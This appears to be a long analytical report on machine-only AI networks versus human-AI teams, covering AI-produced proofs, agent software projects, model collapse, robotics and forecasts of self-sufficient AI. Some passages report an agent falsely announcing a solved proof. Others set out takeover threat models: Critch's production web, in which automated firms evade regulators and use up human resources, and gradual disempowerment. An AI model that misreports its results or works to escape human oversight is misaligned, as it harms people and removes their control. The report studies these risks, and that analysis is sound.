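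The orchestrator is not allowed to guess the answer or favor an approach. This rule may keep a manager's mistaken opinion from misleading every worker. Comparing drafts addresses correlated errors, though the reviewers may miss some of the same errors as the agents they review.

On November 25, Google posted six papers by Cogentic, 274 pages in all. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, nobody intervened after the initial prompt, which asked for a proof and a version that Lean could check. In one paper, Cogentic proved a new limit on the time needed to split a whole number *N* into its prime factors. Mathematicians compare such methods by a formula of roughly this form:

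exp(*c* × (ln *N*)*ᵃ* × (ln ln *N*)^(1 − *a*))

A smaller *a* means the time grows more slowly as the numbers get longer. The best proven value had been 1/2 since 1992, and Cogentic lowered it to 1/3. But the constant *c* for its method is 105, compared with about 1.9 for the method people use in practice, whose speed nobody had proved. According to an independent audit, the new method would become competitive only for numbers of around 60 trillion bits, so it has no practical use for breaking codes, although it does answer the question in Cogentic's prompt.

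A week later, Google DeepMind posted two papers that Cogentic had produced with the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The main paper proves a case of a conjecture that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984. Every whole number above one splits into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields. The class group measures this failure. Its 5-torsion subgroup contains the elements whose fifth power is the identity, the group's equivalent of the number 1. Cohen and Lenstra predicted that the average size of this subgroup across imaginary quadratic fields is exactly 2. For example, the average would be 2 if three-quarters of the fields had a subgroup of size 1 and the rest had one of size 5.

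Mathematicians had proved the matching result for 3-torsion in 1971, but for 5-torsion they couldn't even show that the average was finite. Cogentic first lowered the best known upper limit to one that grows very slowly, and then to a fixed number. After the research team pushed it to look for the exact value, Cogentic proved that the average is greater than 1, and then that it equals 2.

According to 新智元, Pagano worked out the main idea by reading this proof after Cogentic had finished it. He then generalized the idea into a method for every odd prime and gave it to the agents. Cogentic used the method to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and the results in the second paper. Aletheia2, another DeepMind system, used the same approach to lower an upper bound for 7-torsion.

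Other accounts give Pagano a larger part. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that, according to the lab, Cogentic made the first discovery and the later advances under his guidance. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, also writes that Pagano steered the system. In these accounts, the agents still produced the arguments. Pagano's clearest contribution was seeing that one proof contained a method for many problems. Nobody asked Cogentic to look for such a method without him, so it isn't clear whether it needed his help.

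### How much did people's help matter?

A person can take part in machine work without contributing any mathematics. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to work on a famous hypothesis about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. His messages were mostly variations on "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks, reviewed one another's work and found a new lower bound.

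This wasn't strictly machine-only work, because Sumner sent messages while it ran, but a simple program could have sent the same ones. Sumner supplied persistence, which agents often lack. Lyu and colleagues, for example, saw a coding agent stop while much of its program still failed hidden tests.

| Work | People's part during the search | Who or what checked it | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT algorithm | None for the core algorithm | Lean and copies of the model | 14 million output tokens |
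| Aaronson-Ambainis proof | None reported before the first proof | Lean, PSI staff and Stanford researchers | First proof on the third day |
| Six Cogentic papers | None after the initial prompt | AI reviewers and Lean | 274 pages |
| Zeta function bound | Encouragement | Other agents and numerical checks | 31 million output tokens, about 60 agents |
| Cohen-Lenstra proof | Guidance from Pagano and the research team | AI reviewers, Lean and Pagano | 261 pages in two papers |

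The table can't show whether guidance helps, because the results are for different problems. The Cohen-Lenstra proof might have been possible without Pagano, and a mathematician might have led Cogentic to a more useful factoring method.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison by reporting two attempts to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in algebraic geometry. GPT-6 Astra failed with an expert guiding it. Pharos, a system of agents built on the same model and organized like a research group, found a new proof in 20 hours without human help.

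In this case, machines alone did better than a machine with a person, but the person may not have been the reason. Pharos was also organized differently and may have used more computing. A better test would have given Pharos the same expert. The example also comes from the system's developers, and one problem can't show how such comparisons would usually turn out.

### Why proof checkers suit machine-only work

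Mathematics is unusual because a machine can check a finished proof without knowing how anyone found it. Suppose agents make 100 attempts at a proof, and one is correct. An AI reviewer that recognizes the correct proof but also passes 5% of the wrong ones will accept about five wrong proofs, so an accepted proof has only about a one-in-six chance of being right. A proof checker accepts only the correct one, so the agents can keep trying for days without anyone having to read the failed attempts.

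*Viva La Vida* (2026), which follows a group of agents searching for a proof, shows what can go wrong without such a checker. In one run, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly announced that it had solved the problem, with an answer of 3/5, and that a known limit of 2/3 could be improved. A coordinating agent sent the attempt to reviewers based on Gemini, GPT and Claude. The system recorded three rejections, but only the Gemini and GPT reviewers had judged the proof. The third rejection was recorded because a software error had made the Claude reviewer fail.

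Treating a failed review as a rejection keeps out wrong proofs, but it can throw away a correct one. It also makes the group seem more certain than it is, because it counts two opinions as three. A person reading the logs might have noticed the error, but a program that recorded failed reviews separately could have noticed it too.

Even when AI reviewers work properly, they can miss mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that three leading models reviewed work on a problem in number theory for 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify found one, although it used an older model. In OSVerify, one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. How agents divide the checking can therefore matter more than how new the model is, but even OSVerify can't guarantee that no errors remain.

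Even with a proof checker, someone has to compare the theorem in the file with the one in the paper. In the 3-SAT case, Anthropic used AI models for this. OpenAI's Lean file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper gives, but that time still refutes the hypothesis. According to Novaknown, Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers.

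The Lean proofs also differed from the papers in measuring running time on a theoretical type of computer instead of an ordinary one. In November, Carlos Toledo, who was independent of both companies, reported checks that connected the two. Claude agents wrote the checks, and another agent reviewed part of the work. Machines did much of the remaining checking, but some of the connecting steps were still in ordinary prose.

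The remaining human task, comparing the formal statement with the paper, is much smaller than checking a whole proof. Anthropic kept the statement short so that a reader could do this. An hour spent on the comparison adds little delay to a search that took days, and could catch an error that no proof checker would find. The argument for keeping a person is therefore strong here, even though the machines did the hard part alone.

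### Large software projects

Software tests are less exact than proof checkers, but they let agents work in much the same way. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes projects that a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran with models from early 2026 and a purpose-built orchestrator. The agents first wrote a set of tests, then repeatedly revised their program to pass more of them. A bad decision rarely ruined a project, because a failed test would usually reveal it.

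Two of the projects would take people between three and 30 years of work. The author gave the agents one to two hours' worth of written guidance, much of it reusable, and estimated that the agents did three to 12 months of useful work. In one project, the agents' program was in some respects nearly as good as a large commercial product, or better. But it had bugs and lacked some features, and its code was poor. The other project's program was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative.

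The agents often worked on the wrong things and tended to stop before attempting difficult improvements. The author had to remind them of their priorities, tell them to keep going and get them to clean up their code, although the original instructions had asked for this. As in the zeta function project, some of the human help was only encouragement, but choosing priorities took more judgement.

The author expected large benefits from 15 minutes of human advice every day or so, because many of the agents' mistakes were obvious to someone who barely knew the project. At the wages in the GDPval benchmark, that advice would cost about $13 a day. If the author is right, adding it would have made a human-machine system that did better than the agents alone. But the author didn't test this, and noted that the agents weren't very good at using advice.

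How well the agents did depended heavily on how easily they could check their own work. The author divides tasks into three groups:

- Tasks that the agents can check cheaply themselves, such as making a program behave exactly like an existing one.
- Tasks that a developer can check when training a model, but the agents can't easily check while working.
- Tasks that are hard for anyone to check, such as deciding whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

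The author thinks performance drops most between the first two groups. On software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas, the author estimated that agents could succeed half the time at work that would take a person between a month and several years. That was about 20 times as long as on METR's standard tasks. For a 90% success rate, the tasks would have to be much shorter.

When the agents tried to improve an AI research result that people had already refined, they made only between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding ideas and at deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. More tests would not have solved this, because the agents could already measure their results.

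*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and performed experiments, and revised its hypotheses without human help. It was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way, but it too worked within a narrow field that people had set up for it. King writes that human scientists are still better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". Cogentic's factoring result illustrates the difference, since it was possible to prove that the method is faster in theory, but the speedup has no practical effect.

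### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients have paid for, and counts how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

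The best result therefore rose from one project in 40 to about two in five in just over a year, which is very fast for work with no simple automatic test. But a client who relied only on the agent would still have received worse work than the professional's on almost 59% of projects.

The index compares agents with professionals, not with professionals who use agents. Suppose a professional asked Claude Fable 5.2 to draft every project, kept the drafts that were good enough and redid the others. If she could reliably tell which drafts were good enough, she would match the professional standard on every project and save time on many of them. Machines alone wouldn't come close to that. If she sometimes rejected good drafts or accepted bad ones, her advantage would be smaller. The index doesn't measure how often professionals would make those mistakes.

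An agent with a high success rate can still be unreliable. Suppose two agents each do 97% of routine jobs correctly on a single try. One always makes the same mistakes on the same 3% of jobs. The other has a 3% chance of failing each time it tries any job, so it gets a job right five times in a row only about 86% of the time (0.97^5). A client can learn which jobs not to give the first agent, but has to check all of the second agent's work.

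In a machine-only network, other agents would have to do that checking. Repeating each job and comparing the results would expose most of the second agent's mistakes but none of the first agent's, because the first agent makes the same mistakes every time.

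## What would a machine-only network still need from people?

Today's machine-only networks still need people to set their goals, supply knowledge nobody has written down, and build, power and repair their hardware. They need less new human data than some researchers once feared, as long as something other than the model can check their work.

These people don't take part while the agents work, so a network can depend on them and still outperform a mixed group. A chess engine beats every human player even though engineers keep the power on. A mixed group would need the same engineers, so their work gives neither side an advantage. A dependency affects the comparison only if people supply something during the task that improves the result. But every dependency matters in the strongest version of the scenario, where the network keeps running after people disappear.

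### Goals and standards of success

The doctor who ordered the overnight report on the blood-pressure drug spent a minute typing one question. She also decides whether the report answers it, and she may not know exactly what she wants until she sees a draft.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that this kind of work will grow. In a conference talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he divided software development into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone takes responsibility for. Writing code was only about a third of the work, so if machines did it instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would finish just 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan thinks the other two parts are, if anything, expanding, because more code means more to specify and evaluate. He expects evaluation to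 be hard to automate because models improve fastest on tasks with a checkable answer, and no program can check whether a goal was worth pursuing.

Agents that must choose their own direction tend to choose badly. R&D World describes a 2026 test in which agents had six days and $3,000 to do research on their own. They reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, but they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Reviewers scored the papers "reject" and "strong reject".

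This weakness may not last. A model trained on reviewers' scores could learn to predict them and drop a weak idea before spending six days on it. People would still supply the standard, but they would do so in advance, as the doctor did with her question.

Narayanan also makes a moral argument that doesn't depend on how capable machines are. He thinks it would be dystopian for AI to own and run companies, even if it behaved as intended, and that people would give up control over the direction of science if they automated peer review. In his view, human understanding is part of the purpose of science. If so, people are necessary to science by definition, but this doesn't show that they would improve a result measured in some other way.

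A network that only had to maintain itself would depend much less on human standards, because a test can show whether a new copy works. In her post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects people to become worse than useless for physical goals that an alien could judge, such as mining ore or sending an object into space. Her prediction doesn't cover goals that depend on human standards, such as writing a novel worth reading.

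### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but haven't put into words. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and self-driving cars, uses the chip industry to illustrate its importance. If everyone in the industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

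In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debated whether machines could acquire this knowledge. Cotra gave two reasons to think they could: companies will train AI on these jobs because automating them is profitable, and a sufficiently intelligent system could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubted that replacing the staff would make an existing factory run much faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, replied that a shortage of trained workers holds back new factories, which is still a strong reason to automate. Lee agreed that new factories would be profitable, but suspected that they were hard to build because tacit knowledge is hard to pass on.

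Trial and error could be slow here because an advanced chip takes roughly three months to pass through a factory. A system that waited for finished chips could complete only about four rounds of experiments a year, but it could test many settings in each round and measure the chips during production.

Agents would learn much faster from the current experts, but only while those experts still have their jobs. Tacit knowledge also keeps changing, because each new machine has its own faults, and whoever operates it learns them. If agents ran the factories for long enough, they would have this knowledge and people wouldn't.

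### Fresh data

Language models learned most of what they know from human writing, but machines now produce a growing share of the world's text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successive model on text the previous one had written. The writing got worse with each generation. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails.

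Rare material tends to disappear first. For example, if a disease appears in one of every 1,000 documents, a model that writes 1,000 documents for its successor and mentions the disease at the same average rate still has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of never mentioning it. If that happens, neither the successor nor any later model can learn about the disease. Each generation also adds its own mistakes.

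Keeping the human text largely prevents this. The decline was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues retained 10% of the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all of it and added each generation's output, and their models did not collapse. They also proved a result for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. When new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times as large as after the first. When the data accumulate, the error is never more than

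1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = *π*²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

Keeping old data stops the decline but doesn't teach a model anything new, while filtering the model's output can. If a model answers 60 of 100 problems correctly, and a checker accepts all the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, 60 of the 62 answers left for training are right, so the share of right answers rises from 60% to 97%. If the model checks its own answers and accepts right and wrong ones equally often, the share stays at 60%. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that even an imperfect checker can prevent the decline if it is good enough at telling better output from worse.

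A model can also learn from tasks that a program can check, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics and programming problems by rewarding right answers, with no worked solutions at this stage. Its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. People had still chosen the problems, and the model it started from had been trained on human writing. Later that year, *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao and colleagues, described a model that did not need people to choose its problems. It invented its own programming tasks, and a computer ran the code to check the answers.

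The outcome depends on whether reliable information from outside the model reaches each new generation. That information can come from preserved human text, a proof checker or a laboratory instrument. People are hardest to replace as a source of facts about themselves, such as whether a treatment relieved their pain. Without new human data, a machine-only network could therefore keep improving at mathematics, but its knowledge of patients would slowly go out of date.

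### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. The definition includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots that the AI systems would need. To keep running, they would have to repair and eventually replace all of these. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more data centers. They might first make room for more copies by shrinking their software, but there is a limit to how much they could shrink it.

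Ability alone is not enough to meet this definition. AI might be capable of maintaining a power grid, but if people were still doing that work when they died, the power could fail before the AI had built enough robots to take over.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She expects the AI industry to automate its own production quickly, because its companies are eager to adopt new technology and face less regulation than businesses that sell to the public. She doubts that, once the machines are capable enough, regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay their widespread use in the industry by more than a couple of years.

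Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen. It might never happen because the human body may be a kind of technology that steel and plastic can't match. Airplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. The body can also repair itself when a finger is cut, whereas a robot's worn joint needs a new part. Lee makes this argument only tentatively because he thinks sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution.

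Lee argues mainly that physical technology spreads slowly. He saw Starship's delivery robots six years before the debate and expected them to be everywhere soon. They worked well, and the company has grown, but they still aren't everywhere. Waymo's software handled 99% of driving situations correctly ten years ago, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard. Lee expects that even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are affordable and easy to repair.

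Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. She thinks control software limits these robots more than their bodies do, and better software could make many of them useful at once. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a control system that can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours. But if the main problem is hands or joints, better software won't fix it.

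Durability can determine whether a population of robots grows or dies out. Suppose every 100 robots, together with the mines and factories they run, can build 20 new ones a year. If robots last ten years, about ten of every 100 wear out each year and the population grows by about 10%. If they last three years, about 33 wear out and the population shrinks, even if each robot works well.

Cotra also said AI might bypass humanoid robots. Systems much more intelligent than people might direct human and robot laboratory workers to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee found this plausible but thought it could take decades. It is the most speculative part of Cotra's forecast, and evidence about today's robots can do little to confirm or refute it.

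### From AI research to AI production

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applied her three thresholds to AI research and AI production. AI production includes everything needed to make and run AI systems, from chip factories to power plants. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce some output without people, parity when losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people, and supremacy when having people involved lowers output.

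| Order | Milestone | When Cotra expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI research adequacy | Within a couple of years, if it hasn't happened already |
| 2 | AI research parity | Perhaps a couple of years later |
| 3 | AI research supremacy | Within another year |
| 4 | AI production adequacy | As AI and robots spread through the industry |
| 5 | AI production parity | As this continues |
| 6 | AI production supremacy | Last, well after AI first becomes self-sufficient |

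Research is automated first because it mostly needs computers. Cotra thinks that at parity, AI will supply the equivalent of millions of researchers, where thousands of people work today. She expects the systems these AI researchers create to learn new skills, including how to operate robots and make chips, from far less data. After that, automating production would mainly require building enough machines and putting them to work.

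In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Cotra said AI would probably outperform the best human experts at all remote computer work by the early 2030s. Such systems could at first use human labor to build robots. She thought they might then need only a year or two to take over the whole process, from raw materials to finished chips.

Every later step depends on the first three, and the first is hard to observe. Cotra points out that no company would hand all its research to an AI that could only just manage it. Narayanan doubts that progress in research would carry over so easily. An AI system that tests thousands of small changes to its successor and keeps the best ones has improved itself in a sense, but it hasn't shown the creativity of the worldwide research community.

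### What robots can do now

Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable model of its kind. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial of the model on car production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers, succeeding 96% of the time. Another model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

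This is real factory work, but Google didn't disclose the number of attempts or how fast the line ran, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026). If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot would complete an order of ten without a mistake only about 66% of the time.

The model was less reliable on some other tasks, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). It closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts (up from 0% for an earlier model), moved a hanging mug to a table in 75% (up from 29%) and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% (up from 0%). For a ten-year forecast, that rate of improvement is probably more informative than the scores. But none of these tests measures how long a robot works before it needs repair, which is one of Lee's main concerns.

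General-purpose language models can also control robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new settings. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including all ten at each of three tasks: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

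Ordinary housework was much harder. In a total of 90 attempts, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The way a model controls the robot also matters. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they moved a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separate controller trained for movement.

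Robots that work without help may still depend on people's preparation. 第一财经's *平均成功率91%！苹果研究团队披露机器人“大脑”进展* (2026) describes an Apple system that controlled a real humanoid robot in places it had not mapped. It succeeded in 91% of 360 attempts at single tasks and 70% of attempts at combined tasks. However, people had to write prompts and design key poses for each new physical task.

Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year earlier, according to *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, production would pass 100 million a year in under seven years if it quadrupled annually, or in more than 13 if it only doubled. Cotra's ten-year forecast falls between the two.

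But fewer than a fifth of the shipments were for production work, and more than 60% went to research and education. Sales to laboratories can't keep quadrupling for long, so growth will soon depend on whether factories find the robots worth buying. In the same analysis, leading control models score above 97% on some standard tests, but two models scored only 47% and 54% on tests in less familiar settings.

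### How long does a bottleneck last?

Lee expects people and robots to continue to complement each other for a long time. A simple robot bolted to a factory floor can often do 90% of a job if a person carries the parts to it. That arrangement is cheaper than a humanoid robot that does everything, so a company may automate most of the work and still hire people for the rest.

When every task is necessary, the slowest one limits output. Suppose a telephone company has ten workers, and each kilometer of cable takes one worker a day to plan and a day of climbing poles to install. The company can install five kilometers a day. If software takes over the planning, all ten workers can climb, and they can install ten kilometers a day. Faster planning software wouldn't increase output further, because nobody would be free to use the extra plans.

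The climbers have also become more valuable. One more climber used to add half a kilometer of cable a day and now adds a full kilometer, so the company can afford to pay her up to twice as much if it can sell the extra cable at the same price. If machines eventually did 99% of the work and the same people did the remaining 1%, output could rise a hundredfold before the company ran short of workers.

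Narayanan gives real examples of this effect. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. AI has made radiologists faster, and their number has grown too.

The reply is that a bottleneck lasts only until someone automates it too. If a robot can climb the poles and install a kilometer of cable a day for $50, the company has no reason to pay a person more than $50 for the same work. It can then expand by adding robots instead of hiring people. The number of bank tellers in the United States has since fallen as customers have moved to online and phone banking.

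Cotra applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. She told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow growth often assume there will be bottlenecks. In her view, a particular bottleneck, once examined, may be a reason to doubt that growth will reach 1,000% a year, but not a reason to think it will stay near 2%. Her opponents answer that electricity, computers and the internet all seemed likely to speed up growth, but none pushed it far above 2%.

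Automating one bottleneck after another could still take a long time, because the last 1% of the work consists of many different tasks in different places. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile, and someone else has to crawl under a floor to connect a cable. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people, wearing cameras and following an AI's instructions through earpieces, might be enough to support a population of AI systems. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra guessed that tens of millions are needed today.

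Companies can sometimes avoid a difficult task by changing the surroundings. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most work if the machines they operate had bigger knobs. He watches humanoid robots most closely because a robot that can do most of what a person can would remove many bottlenecks at once, while a robot that only climbs poles removes one. If automation advances rapidly but companies make few humanoids, he will take it as a sign that people are still essential.

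## Would competition remove people from the network or keep them in it?

A machine-only network could replace a mixed group even if its work were worse, because companies choose the more profitable option. Suppose a hospital would pay $300 for a report on drug trials that an expert has reviewed, and $250 for one that only machines have checked. If the machines cost $1 and the review costs $86, as in GDPval, the seller earns $213 on the reviewed report and $249 on the other, so it will drop the expert even though she makes the report better.

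People can also stay in the network when they make its work worse. If the law requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis, a hospital must keep one even if she lowers accuracy from the machine's 90% to 85%. Better performance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine-only network to form.

Competition may favor human-AI teams at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how relying on AI assistants can weaken people's control over their own lives, predicts that workers will compete with these teams before they compete with autonomous agents.

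### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear in a network of agents that each lack general ability, which they call patchwork AGI. For example, one agent that can only search, another that can only extract figures and a third that can only run calculations could together produce a financial analysis that none could produce alone.

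One reason to expect this is that models have uneven abilities. A model may solve doctoral-level problems and fail at something easy, so agents with different tools and training can fill one another's gaps. Models with fewer gaps need fewer partners, so this reason has become weaker since 2025, when most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a person three hours.

The argument from cost has held up better. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies have a reason to use cheaper specialists wherever they are good enough. At the prices Artificial Analysis listed in November 2026, sending 100 tasks to the top model would cost about $2,650. Sending the hardest five to the top model and the other 95 to a model that costs $1.01 per task would cost about $230. But the company would need a way to identify the hardest five, and the programs Chen tested were poor at choosing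 between models.

Agents can also exchange far more information than people can, and shared technical standards make it easier for them to find and use one another's skills. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network's growth to depend on how much it costs to connect agents to existing businesses. They expect few connections if the cost stays high, but if it falls close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards.

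People could belong to such a network without directing it. If agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow or physical tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense". The roles are the opposite in the overnight report on the blood-pressure drug, where the doctor chooses the question and takes no part in the work. But Tomašev and colleagues also describe a mature economy of agents in which people mainly direct and verify, so their hypothesis doesn't require people to lose control.

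### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade in a controlled market, or sandbox. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper, classifies these markets partly by their permeability, meaning how freely activity passes between the market and the outside world. A sealed market would be safer but less useful, so Tomašev and colleagues prefer one with a limited number of monitored openings. They propose four layers of protection:

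- Market rules would tie each agent to a legal owner and make it deposit money that it loses if it causes harm. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading in an emergency, as exchanges do after sudden price movements.
- Minimum standards would require each agent to resist manipulation and to stop when an authorized overseer orders it to.
- Programs and trained people would monitor the market for collusion, concentrations of computing power and sudden jumps in ability.
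- Governments would add liability rules, insurance requirements, limits on monopolies and international agreements.

Agents would pay fees for the problems they cause others. An agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee because it would make searching harder for everyone, while one that added new, verified information would pay little.

The four layers work well together only if they have different weaknesses. If each one independently misses 10% of dangerous actions, one in 10,000 gets past all four, but if they all miss the same actions, one in ten gets through.

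Competition also discourages these protections. Safety checks take time and computing power, so an agent that runs them is slower and more expensive than one that skips them. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay more for certified agents, but acknowledge that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance. They also want people to approve actions that affect the outside world, but warn that agents might produce more requests than people can check.

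### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story about where such competition could lead in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021):

1. Software that advises managers becomes good enough to manage the staff itself. Companies that use it make decisions faster, and the others fall behind.
2. Mostly automated companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another, until together they need nothing from companies outside the group. Critch calls this group the production web.
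3. Software and robots replace nearly all of their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
4. The companies stop waiting for human-run banks and pay one another in digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they would need to follow what is happening.
5. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers are worse off. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
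6. People finally realize that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, but they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until no one can survive.

In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with loose rules then attract the companies and grow rich, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Competitive pressure to produce more leads all three versions to the same outcome.

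Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it doesn't matter who leads. Shutting down one company or making its AI safe might therefore change little.

In a discussion of the story, Critch described a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to keep the company's decisions in line with what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down. Suppose the table shows how much the company's owners value each outcome, counting both profit and control.

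| | Rival keeps its meetings | Rival drops its meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its meetings | 10 | 4 |
| Company drops its meetings | 14 | 6 |

The company does better by dropping the meetings whatever its rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with 6 instead of the 10 they would each have had by keeping their meetings. An agreement could solve the problem, but antitrust law can make agreements between competitors difficult. The company would keep its meetings, however, if an unsupervised chief executive made mistakes expensive enough to turn the 14 into a 9 and the 6 into a 3.

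### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of argument from companies to culture and government in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

A company that replaces its workers saves money, but those workers lose their wages and their bargaining power. A government that no longer needs people's labor has less reason to serve them. Machines also produce more of the stories, news and arguments that shape what people want, possibly including arguments for giving machines more control. These changes can reinforce one another. For example, rich automated companies can influence laws and public opinion in favor of further automation.

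Critch's story and the gradual disempowerment argument share several premises:

- Machines can do almost every important job, including management, more cheaply than people.
- Companies and countries that keep people in control fall seriously behind.
- Competitors fail to agree on limits, and governments fail to impose them.
- Automated institutions pursue goals such as output or profit even when these harm people.
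- People can't reverse the process once they recognize it.

### Can people stop working and keep control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can lose their wages and still own the companies. If AI systems own nothing, all the income goes to human owners. If the systems earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people's hands. He thinks this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that does what its developers intend.

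Critics of the production web similarly argued that an automated company that serves its shareholders can trade as fast as any other and still pay them the profits. Critch replied that serving human interests might be only a small disadvantage in the long run, but that companies that ignore those interests could gain a decisive lead early on.

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument doubt that formal ownership would continue to give people control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends the money. One reply is that this comparison suggests a violent struggle more than an unnoticed decline, because Charles I fought a war against Parliament and was beheaded.

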